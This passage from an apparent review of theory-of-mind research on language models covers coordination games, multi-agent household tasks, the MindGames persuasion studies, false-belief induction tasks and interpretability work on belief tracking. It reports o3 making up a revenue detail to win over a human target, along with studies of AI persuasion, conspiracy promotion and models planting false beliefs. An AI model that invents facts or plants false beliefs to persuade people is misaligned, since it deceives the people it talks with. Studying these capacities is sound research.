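A game can test beliefs more directly if the best move depends on what the partner knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed one at Google called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST). It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. If two people who can't communicate are offered a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, they often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

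In EAST, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, in random order. They win if they pick the same word without communicating. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The prompts also state what each player knows about the other, which varies across three conditions.

| Condition | What both players know | Expected word |
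|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | One is a tailor and one is a surgeon | stitches |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's | One is a surgeon | scalpel |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Neither profession | bicycle |

The one-sided condition is the closest to a false-belief story. The tailor knows both professions and may be drawn to "stitches", but has to realise that the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. The surgeon has to realise that surgery is the only profession they both know about. When neither knows the other's profession, each has to ignore their own and find a word that would stand out to anybody.

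Two players choosing at random from four words would match in 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 25% of games. They would match on the expected word in only 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25%, so the chance level for a score depends on whether it counts all matches or only those on the expected word.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten scenarios in all three conditions, using three prompts, for a total of 90 games per model. The prompts asked for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning about what each player knew. With every prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched on the expected word in nearly every game when one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge.

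Most of the other models did far worse. Even when both players knew everything, these models usually failed to match or matched on a word other than the expected one. In the one-sided condition, they matched on the expected word in about 20–30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, most did so in 10–30% of games with the most helpful prompt and almost never with the other two.

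Each combination of model, condition and prompt had only ten games, so 20% means two successes. A pair choosing at random would get at least two out of ten about 13% of the time, and at least three about 2% of the time. The data can separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from the rest, but they provide little evidence about which of the weaker models is better.

### Where the players went wrong

In the one-sided condition, the player who knew more usually caused the failure to coordinate. The tailor tended to pick "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon could guess its partner's profession. One model wrote "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor", although its prompt stated the opposite. When neither player knew the other's profession, at least one usually picked the word for its own profession.

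Rocca and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the errors in the models' written reasoning. In the one-sided condition, the most common errors were misstating or ignoring what the other player knew. When neither knew, the most common was egocentric projection, their term for treating a private association as if it were obvious to everyone. When both knew, models made strange connections between words or invented goals such as being original. One model reasoned that a surgeon would choose "fabric" because the body's tissues are a kind of fabric.

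These labels are not fully independent of the scores, because the judge saw which word the model had chosen and which profession it belonged to. The definition of egocentric projection includes choosing one's own word, so it is unsurprising that the label was common where players did so. The researchers thought the labels looked reliable when they read through them, but had not yet measured how often the judge agreed with human annotators.

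In many failed games, a player described both players' knowledge correctly. Some of these players may still have chosen badly, but others may have chosen well and failed only because their partner chose badly.

### Sensible choices that count as failures

The players' only instruction in the prompt is to pick the same word. They are not told that one word is expected, and a pair can win by following some simple rules, without thinking about each other's knowledge.

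| Rule that both players follow | Both know | Only the tailor knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the word for your own profession | no match | no match | no match |
| Pick the word that goes with two of the others ("stitches") | match, as expected | match on another word | match on another word |
| Pick the odd one out ("bicycle") | match on another word | match on another word | match, as expected |

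A pair that always picked the odd one out would win all 90 games but fail 60 of them on Rocca and colleagues' main measure. Always picking the first word alphabetically would also win every game. These rules work especially well because each model plays with a copy of itself, which is likely to favour the same rule.

"Stitches" is a reasonable choice even when neither player knows the other's profession. Both players can see the list, and "stitches" stands out as the only word that goes with two others, just as "bicycle" does as the only one that goes with none. Rocca and colleagues regard any word linked to a profession as arbitrary in this condition, but a match on "stitches" would show that the players had found a focal point.

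The same defence doesn't work for most of the failures. If the tailor picks "fabric" and the surgeon picks "scalpel", they lose, and thinking about the partner would show why. A model that chooses the word for its own profession when neither profession is shared knowledge has made a mistake on any reading of the game. It is harder to say whether the mistake comes from weak ToM. The prompt assigns the model a persona, and models learn to stay in character, so it may choose "fabric" because a tailor would. A tester could check by giving the same words to players without professions. If they matched easily, the persona would be an auxiliary demand that had hidden some of their ability to coordinate.

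No single condition can distinguish a player who tracks knowledge from one who follows a fixed rule, but the three together can. Each rule in the table gets at most one condition right, whereas a player who considers what both players know should change words between conditions. I would count a scenario as passed only if the pair finds the expected word in all three conditions, which two players choosing at random would do once in 4,096 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the first two conditions are impressive because no fixed choice of word type would have produced both.

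The scenarios need more work. Two of the ten pair a tailor with a surgeon and use almost the same words, and a third also has a surgeon and a scalpel. The shared word is supposed to be less typical of each profession than that profession's own word, but most people would probably connect a carpenter with the shared word "hammer" before "sawdust". Rocca and colleagues acknowledge they haven't yet verified these associations.

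Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, judged the reasoning and was the best player. Its role as judge can't have affected the match rates, which only require comparing two words. Writing the scenarios might have helped it, since the words it associates with surgeons are also the words it would predict a surgeon to choose. Having a second model write another set of scenarios, as Gandhi and colleagues did for BigToM, would test for this. Apart from Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the other players were open-weight models with 1 to 31 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

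Rocca and colleagues left testing people to future work, so we don't know how many human pairs would settle on "bicycle". Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, show why a human comparison matters. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the option that stood out often depended on culture. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above. More reasoning didn't help, and one model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on a shuffled list.

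Models can therefore find focal points, sometimes as well as people do, but the models' focal points may differ from people's. EAST's expected words come from its designers' analysis of the game. Results from human pairs would show whether people choose the same words.

### From stories to a shared household

EAST lasts for one move, while *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on longer tasks in a simulated house, where two to four agents have to move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent has private information, cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers check whether the agents completed the task and ask them what the others know, for example what state one agent thinks the fridge is in. Each episode therefore gets a functional score for the task and a literal score for the answers.

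In one task, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but was barred from the kitchen, where the cabinet stood. It worked on its own chores for 15 turns without telling anyone. Meanwhile, a second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third to put the frame there. By the time the first agent mentioned cabinet 43, the episode was nearly over. To do better, it would have had to realise early that its partners didn't know the right cabinet and would act anyway.

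Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model succeeded in all three runs on their hard tasks, although the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. These figures use different standards, so the table gives the average across the seven models for each, calculated from the paper's results.

| Tasks and standard | Completed the task | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, single run | 5% | 45% |
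| Hard, all three runs | 0% | 16% |
| Standard, single run | 19% | 19% |
| Standard, all three runs | 6% | 6% |

The hard tasks show a large gap by either measure. The standard tasks show none, and Gemini-Pro completed a larger share of them (39.2%) than it answered questions correctly (27.5%). Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers produced the hard tasks. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and for the hard set it drew more of those examples from tasks that models had failed. This lowers the completion rate without necessarily making the questions harder, and every model answered the hard set's questions better than the standard set's. EnactToM therefore shows that answering correctly doesn't guarantee acting well, but the size of the gap depends on which tasks the testers chose.

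To rule out simple clumsiness as the cause of failures, the researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone knew all the private information. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible. The researchers also examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with tracking or sharing knowledge. Some of those attributions are debatable. In one case, an agent closed a fridge that the team needed open, which they describe as a failure to consider how its teammates would respond. But the agent's private instructions were to have the fridge closed, so it may have understood its teammates well and put its own goal first.

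*ToMAS* (2026) notes the same difficulty in other settings, citing work in which capable models coordinated badly even when they had nothing to lose by helping. An agent that doesn't pass on a fact may not have noticed that its partner needs it, or may have noticed and not helped. *ToMAS* also notes that the evidence on functional ToM comes from abstract games, isolated questions and simulated households. When teams of AI agents fail at real work, the cause may instead be a badly designed procedure or a faulty tool. To separate these causes, a tester could pause the agent just before it acts, ask it in a separate copy of the conversation what its partner needs to know, and then let the original continue. If the copy names the missing fact and the original never sends it, the agent probably knew what its partner needed, although the question itself may have prompted the answer.

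## Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden

Persuasion can demand more than noticing what a partner doesn't know and passing on a useful fact. To persuade a friend to become vegan, it helps to find out whether she cares about animals, worries about the environment or has little time to cook, and then work out which argument would change her mind. Psychologists use the term planning ToM for finding out what another person knows and wants, and planning how to change it, to bring about a choice. Functional ToM, by contrast, only requires adapting to a partner.

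Psychologists use persuasion to test children, for example by asking them to pick the argument most likely to win over a puppet. But ordinary persuasion is a poor test of a language model, because the model can win with a stock argument that works on most people. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MindGames, a game in which stock arguments have no effect.

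### A target that ignores rhetoric

In MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, so there are nine facts about the proposals. The persuader knows all nine and has eight messages, of up to 300 characters each, to win the target's support for one particular proposal. The target knows only five of the facts. It likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each attribute, and it chooses the proposal that best fits those preferences, given the facts it knows.

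The researchers set up every game so that the target starts out favouring a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Learning two of the four facts it lacks would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose the third, so a persuader who honestly discloses everything always loses.

The follow-up study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gives an example about AI policy. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target likes safety, fast development and public trust. It doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B speeds up development and raises public trust. The table shows how its choice could change, with invented values for the five facts it already knows. Each effect it likes adds a point,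 each one it dislikes subtracts a point, and each fact it doesn't know counts as zero.

| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | The target chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its first choice in a tie |
| Also that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also both facts about B | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The right facts to disclose depend on what the target values. If this target disliked fast development, the first disclosure would make A less appealing to it. The target's values and the facts it lacks vary from game to game, so no single set of disclosures works every time.

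In the first experiments, the target was a program. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, believed whatever facts it was told and ignored every other kind of appeal. GPT-4o identified any facts or questions in each of the persuader's messages, and the program then gave a scripted reply. In the shown condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and could win with one well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, the persuader had to ask the target for this information.

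A persuader that disclosed facts at random would occasionally win. If it makes *n* disclosures, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both useful facts then come up among the other seven. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues used a higher chance level, 10%, for games against the program.

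### Questions asked and facts disclosed

The 2025 study compared OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview with 124 people. With the target's mental states shown, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. With them hidden, people won 29%, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than the 10% chance level. (The paper's comparisons imply a hidden success rate of anywhere from 10% to 20% for o1-preview.)

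The 2026 study repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and compared it with the same human results.

| Condition | Persuader | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | People | 6.1 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Hidden | o3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Shown | People | 3.4 | 2.4 | 22% |
| Shown | o3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 65% |

By the formula above, disclosing five random facts would win 7.4% of games, so o3's 6% in the hidden condition is about what we would expect if it chose facts at random. Disclosing two or three random facts would win only 2% to 5%. People disclosed about that many and won 29%, so at least some of them must have been choosing facts to suit the target.

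o3 did ask questions, but it could ask them too late. In one lost game, it opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It didn't ask about the target's values until its fourth message, when it learned that the target disliked both. It then claimed that another effect was a "10-point swing", although effects in the game have no sizes, and the target ignored this. In a game that a person won, the persuader began by asking what the target was choosing and what it liked and disliked. The order matters because a persuader can't take back a fact that makes the wrong proposal attractive.

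A persuader in the hidden condition has to find out what the target thinks, then work out which facts to disclose. o3 was good at the second step, since it succeeded in 65% of games in the shown condition. If it did that step equally well in the hidden condition, it could have found out what it needed in only about 9% of games (0.06 / 0.65).

Moore and colleagues also tried different kinds of help for o1-preview in the hidden condition, with 20 games for each. A hint that it might ask about the target's preferences did not improve its results. Showing it an example of a well-played game raised its success rate to 60%. Making it choose from a fixed menu of moves, which included asking what the target knew and liked, raised the rate to 80%, about the same as when it was shown the target's mental states.

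So o1-preview could use the answers to its questions, but it didn't reliably plan to get them. The menu also made the game easier because GPT-4o no longer had to interpret the messages. The researchers checked GPT-4o's interpretations of 74 messages from the later study and found that it had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the target understanding every move.

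### Why seeing the target's beliefs didn't help people

People won 22% of games when they were shown what the target thought and 29% when this was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the hidden condition was hard because people had to work out what the target thought, showing them should have helped. The comparison is less reliable because the researchers had to rerun the shown condition later after an error.

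Moore and colleagues predicted that someone who relies on planning ToM would do well in the hidden condition and gain little from being shown the target's mental states. People's results fit the second half of that prediction, but they would also fit if people were bad at the second step, working out which facts to disclose. A persuader has to keep track of nine facts, which five of them the target knows, and the target's three values, or seventeen items in all. A language model can reread all of them at any point, while a person doing the sums mentally may lose track.

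A later experiment supports this explanation. Moore and colleagues gave people the target's role, assigned them values and paid them to choose the proposal that best fitted those values. Before anyone had tried to persuade them, about half chose a proposal that fitted less well. Their task required the same kind of sum as the persuader's, but with fewer items.

People may also ask questions out of habit, since they asked more than three per game even when the answers were on the screen. Asking wastes messages on this target, but it is sensible with real people, whose views may have changed.

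The evidence that people used planning ToM is therefore their 29% success rate in the hidden condition, not the similarity between the two conditions. Only some participants provided that evidence. In the 2025 study, some persuaded the target in every game they played, while others never did, even with up to five attempts. The researchers suspected that many participants had trouble reading and understanding the instructions.

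### Persuading people instead of a program

The 2026 study then replaced the program with human targets in two more experiments. In one, the targets role-played assigned values and earned a $1 bonus if they chose the best proposal. In the other, they acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey that asked, for example, whether they wanted AI development to speed up or slow down. The table shows the share of games each persuader won and the number of games.

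| Human targets | Persuader | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned values | People | 34% of 44 | 35% of 62 |
| Assigned values | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 |
| Own values | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 |
| Own values | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 |

In the hidden condition, o3 had lost almost every game against the program, but it won 51% of its games against people playing a role. Human persuaders won 34% of theirs. o3's lead over them was not statistically significant in this condition, though it was in the shown condition.

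o3 hadn't become better at finding out what its targets thought. In the hidden condition with assigned values, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and disclosed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.6 questions and disclosed 1.9 facts. Oddly, o3 asked more questions (2.2) when it could already see the answers.

To see how these games were won, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 and the human persuaders would each have persuaded it in only 2% of games. These figures are probably too low because GPT-4o missed some disclosures, but that can't account for most of the gap between them and the actual win rates. If GPT-4o missed about a quarter of the disclosures, it would still have caught both useful facts more than half the time. So o3 and the human persuaders must have achieved most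 of their wins in ways that would not have worked on the program.

People, for example, were more accommodating. When two proposals suited them equally well, they could go along with the persuader, whereas the program stuck with its first choice. They also volunteered information about what they wanted. The researchers found almost no cases where a person's choice served their assigned values worse than the program's choice would have, so people were not being fooled into bad choices.

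Persuaders could also say things that had nothing to do with the nine facts. o3 won a game about ocean energy in which it told the target that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The game's description of the proposal covered only energy production, marine ecosystems and the local economy, so o3 had made this up. An invented detail like this can persuade someone even if the persuader knows only the topic of conversation and nothing about the person.

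### The games that were left out

These results cover less than half the games played. Of the 413 games with assigned values, the researchers dropped 47 that nobody finished and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't fit those values, leaving 184. They excluded the 182 because a target who had misunderstood the values might change their mind later only to correct the mistake. But the remaining targets followed the instructions most carefully, and they may not respond to persuasion as other people do.

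The main result holds when the researchers add those 182 games back. o3 and human persuaders still did better than chance in the hidden condition, and o3 still beat people in the shown condition. Its advantage over people in the hidden condition remained uncertain after correction for the number of comparisons.

The experiment on people's own values is weaker. The researchers excluded 224 of its 422 games because the target's first choice didn't match the survey, and another 52 because they were unfinished. Among o3's completed games, they excluded 72% in the hidden condition and 78% in the shown condition. This suggests the survey was a poor guide to what people wanted, or that many targets didn't choose carefully. o3's 94% comes from 17 wins in 18 games. With the mismatched games included, o3 no longer did significantly better in the shown condition than in the hidden one, but it did significantly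 better than people in both.

### Why winning an argument doesn't measure ToM

Larger studies of persuasion also point to explanations other than ToM. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics and prepared in advance. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

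Hackenburg and colleagues traced this advantage to how much information the AI systems could supply, and how quickly. When they restricted an AI to human typing speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could match it. These limits did not reduce the AI's ability to work out what someone thinks, so they should have made much less difference if that ability had been the main source of its advantage.

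Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, likewise attribute the persuasiveness of language models to the large amounts of relevant evidence they can present. In their experiments, models told to argue for a conspiracy theory were far less effective when they were also told to use only accurate information. This instruction restricted what the models could say without restricting what they could infer about the listener.

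It is less clear that the amount of information explains o3's success in MindGames. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 persuaded human targets partly by giving them a great deal of information. But when they accounted for both the number of facts disclosed and message length, disclosing more facts did not predict success, and when values were assigned, longer messages went with less success. o3's messages were more than twice as long as people's, so the effect of length is hard to separate from other differences between o3 and people.

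A model can therefore score highly in persuasion with good ToM, poor ToM or none. To learn about ToM from persuasion, a tester needs a target that responds only to messages chosen for its particular beliefs and values. Such a target will be less like a real person, so a model that fails to persuade it may still be very persuasive in practice.

### Associative and causal ToM

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people without planning ToM, and they suggest that it has a different kind of ToM from ours. On their account, associative ToM links observable cues to behaviour, like the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Causal ToM represents beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so someone can change the behaviour by changing those beliefs and desires. They think that people have both kinds and that o3 may have only the associative kind.

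This would explain why o3 did well only in the shown condition. When the target's knowledge and values were listed, o3 could look for facts that matched the values, assuming the target would back whichever proposal suited those values best. In the hidden condition, it had to recognise that it didn't yet know enough to choose. Someone with a causal model of the target would see which parts of the model were missing and ask about them.

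The results give much more support to the claim that o3 didn't plan how to uncover the target's hidden beliefs than to the distinction between two kinds of ToM. Even in the shown condition, o3 had to work out how a new belief would combine with the target's desires to change the target's choice. That is close to what Moore and colleagues mean by causal ToM, and o3 did it about three times as often as people did. Its difficulty was gathering information. A model that fully understood how beliefs cause choices, but tended to start arguing before asking anything, would produce the same results.

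The researchers acknowledge that o3 might have failed because of limits in multi-step planning, memory or keeping track of what it had learned. Simple forgetting seems unlikely, since o3 handled the same number of items well when they were listed. Planning is harder to rule out, because only the hidden condition requires a persuader to give up a message now for a better one later.

They also acknowledge that the program's lack of cooperation may have put o3 at a disadvantage. Language models learn mostly from conversations in which people volunteer relevant information, and the program never did. It had a stock reply offering to answer questions about what it knew and liked, but it gave this reply only to messages that neither disclosed a fact nor asked a question. A persuader that kept disclosing facts might never see it.

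One of the 2025 variants could help separate ToM from planning. In it, the persuader wants an automated screening system to approve a scientific experiment that uses and produces rare metals, and the instructions avoid words such as "think" and "believe". Moore and colleagues gave this version only to models, and only with the system's information hidden. If a model also did much worse on this version when the information was hidden than when it was shown, it would have a problem gathering information in general. If it did much worse only when the target was described as another player, the problem would more likely be with ToM.

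### Bringing about a belief by acting

Persuasion is only one way of changing what someone believes. Anne, for example, gives Sally a false belief by moving the marble. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) puts models in Anne's position. The model receives a list of goals, for example that Olivia is in the cafeteria, the laptop is in the reception, and Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. It can achieve these by moving Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moving the laptop to the reception, where she can't see it.

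The researchers adapted ExploreToM's story-building program to make 600 tasks, with up to three sets of goals each, in settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Some goals involved second-order beliefs. Six models attempted all the tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. The models also took a question-and-answer version, in which they read a story where the goals had been achieved and had to answer every question about it correctly. The table gives results for five of the models. Some results are calculated from the paper's statistics.

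| | Answered questions (false beliefs) | Brought about false beliefs | Brought about true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| People | not tested | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% | 86% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions, but it brought about the false beliefs in only a third of tasks. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It also brought about the beliefs in 74 tasks whose questions it had failed to answer, so a question-and-answer test would be a poor guide to which beliefs this model could bring about.

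The false-belief goals are a better test of ToM than the true-belief goals. Slater and colleagues argue that true-belief goals also require ToM, because the model has to make sure the characters see what happens, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's results suggest they require little of it. Everyone starts in the same room, so a model can probably achieve many of these goals by moving people and objects to the right places without considering who is watching.

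The researchers see the lower scores on false beliefs as encouraging for safety, since deceiving someone usually requires a false belief. But the difference was only 8 points for GPT-5. The scores also measure what the models could do when told to, so they are little evidence of whether the models would choose to deceive anyone.

GPT-5's lead over people also needs some qualification. The human participants had passed two practice tasks, but they had no special expertise and made only one attempt at each task. The models gave their commands in text, while people used a visual drag-and-drop display, which the researchers introduced after people did unexpectedly badly with a text version.

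### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-5 is newer than o3, but its 80% on Slater and colleagues' tasks doesn't show that models have overcome the problem MindGames exposed. The tasks don't require the model to find out what the characters know or want. It learns the rules by which they form beliefs, and they always go where it sends them. This makes the tasks closer to MindGames' shown condition, in which o3 already did well.

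Nobody appears to have published results from the hidden condition for any model newer than o3, which dates from April 2025. o3 did no better than o1-preview, but OpenAI and its competitors have released several generations of models since. o1-preview reached 80% with a menu of moves, which suggests that a fairly small change in how a model approaches the conversation could make a large difference. Moore and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run the same games on a current model.

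## Looking inside the model for the beliefs it tracks

All the tests so far judge a model by what it writes or does. With an open-weight model, researchers can also read and change the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the model works out what Sally believes, some of those numbers should represent her belief, and changing them should change every answer that depends on that belief. If it only recognises a familiar kind of story, there may be no such numbers.

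A model turns each word of a story into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of steps called layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. After the final layer, the activations at the last word determine what the model writes next.

### Reading a belief from the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They record the activations for many stories in which they know what the character believes, fit the probe to predict the belief, and test it on new stories. A common kind calculates

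P(yes) = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where each *x* is an activation, the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from the fitting, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used probes on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers gave the model BigToM's stories about people such as Noor the barista. They followed each story with a statement, such as one about the milk in Noor's story, and recorded the activations at the last word. One set of probes had to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether the character would think it was true.

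| Noor | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor think so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| doesn't see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| doesn't see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

Probes on many of the attention heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most probes for what Noor thought did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. A probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of "the statement is true" and "Noor saw the swap" matches the last column of the table. These heads must therefore have carried some combination of the two facts, rather than just a trace of the story's wording.

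However, a probe shows only that the information is present. A network combines facts in many ways, and some of those combinations may not affect its answer. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the activations

In an intervention, researchers change some of the activations while the model processes a story, leave everything else alone, and check whether the model's answer changes as they predicted. They can add to the activations, which is called steering, or replace them with activations from another story.

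Zhu and colleagues steered the heads whose probes had worked best. They shifted the activations in the direction that a probe associated with a particular answer, or in a random direction as a control. The table shows how often the models then correctly identified Noor's belief.

| Model and direction of the push | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
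| Mistral-7B, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, "Noor thinks it is true" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, "Noor thinks it is true, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no push | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, "Noor thinks it is true, but it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, while a random push had no effect. But Zhu and colleagues pushed the models towards treating Noor as mistaken in every story. In DeepSeek this mostly replaced one kind of error with another, since the share of pairs with both answers right rose by only one point. In Mistral that share rose from 31% to 58%. Mistral probably already represented whether Noor saw the swap, but its answers were too biased towards what was actually true to show it.

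A direction found with questions about Noor's belief also had some effect on Mistral's answers about what she would do. The accuracy of these answers rose from 30% to 40% when she was mistaken and fell from 92% to 90% when she wasn't. This is modest evidence that the same representation affects more than one kind of answer.

Later researchers have steered models more selectively. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates how models work, identifies separate attention heads for two belief states. Adjusting the heads that suited each question improved answers more reliably than a hint in the prompt, and made no more than 1.4% of previously correct answers wrong.

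### How a model keeps track of Bob and Carla

Steering shows that some activations matter, but not how the model arrives at its answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to trace the whole process. They wrote very simple stories, such as this one:

Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer. Then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee.

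Neither character can see what the other does unless the story says so. A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, which answered more than 90% of such questions correctly.

According to Prakash and colleagues, Llama gives each person, container and drink a label for its place in the order. Bob is the first person, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. Llama then stores all three labels at the word "beer". It does the same for Carla, the cup and coffee.

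When Llama reaches the question, it copies the labels of the person and container named in the question to the last word of the prompt. Attention heads find the place in the story with matching labels and retrieve the drink's label. Llama then uses that label in the same way to retrieve the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. Labelling the information for later retrieval makes sense because the model processes the story before the question.

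The best evidence for this account is an intervention that made Llama give an answer it gives for neither story on its own. Suppose that in a second story Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama answers "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the new one. The researchers copied the activations at the last word from the new story into the original. If these activations contained the word "tea", Llama should now answer "tea". If they contained only the label "first drink", Llama should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which it did.

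| Layers at which they copied the activations | Llama's answer | What the activations contained |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | the label "first drink" |
| after 56 | tea | the word "tea" |

So Llama first identifies which drink to name, then retrieves the word for it a few layers later. A model that had only associated Carla with coffee would not be expected to answer "beer".

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels stored at the two drinks without changing the drinks. Llama then answered "beer" to the question about Carla. They also changed the labels at the names of the people and containers. The answer changed only if they kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies of each label changed together and still matched, as the account predicts.

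If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Llama should say that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama creates another label at that sentence and uses it to look back when it reaches the question. Copying the sentence's activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee", but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations at the question worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to copy both, which is consistent with the two copies of the label having to match. They think this lookback retrieves Carla's label, which would let Llama use the information stored under her name to answer questions about Bob. They could not confirm this with only two characters.

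### Where the evidence stops

These experiments make it very unlikely that Llama answers such questions by recalling a memorised story. But the stories lack the conflict between belief and reality that Dennett thought a test needed, because the characters either know what is in a container or have no belief about it. The prompt also gives the model the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, which is much of what a ToM test would normally check. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the account describes only its successes.

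Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also found signs of it in BigToM's more natural stories, which do include false beliefs. The labels appeared in similar layers there but in different parts of the model's activations, and BigToM's structure ruled out some of the experiments. When stories had three people and three containers, all three models could handle those in which nobody could see anyone else, but none could reliably handle those about who could see whom.

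*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* adds the missing conflict between belief and reality, with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one part of the activations held the colour, and changing it affected answers about Anna's belief and about reality almost equally. A different part, at the end of the question, selected which colour to report. When the researchers copied in that part from a sentence about somebody's belief about the colour of a different object, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. It never gave the colour from the other sentence. Removing this part from the model OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero.

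The same study shows that relying on a probe can lead researchers to look for a mechanism in the wrong place. A probe of the model's activations at the colour word identified with 100% accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. But the part of those activations that controlled the model's answers did not distinguish between the two.

Interventions can also mislead, because researchers who are free to choose any mapping between a network and a proposed algorithm, however complicated, can make almost any network appear to follow that algorithm. The studies by Prakash and Steele limit this risk by using simple mappings and predicting results that merely fitting a mapping would be unlikely to produce, such as "beer".

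### Beliefs or bookkeeping

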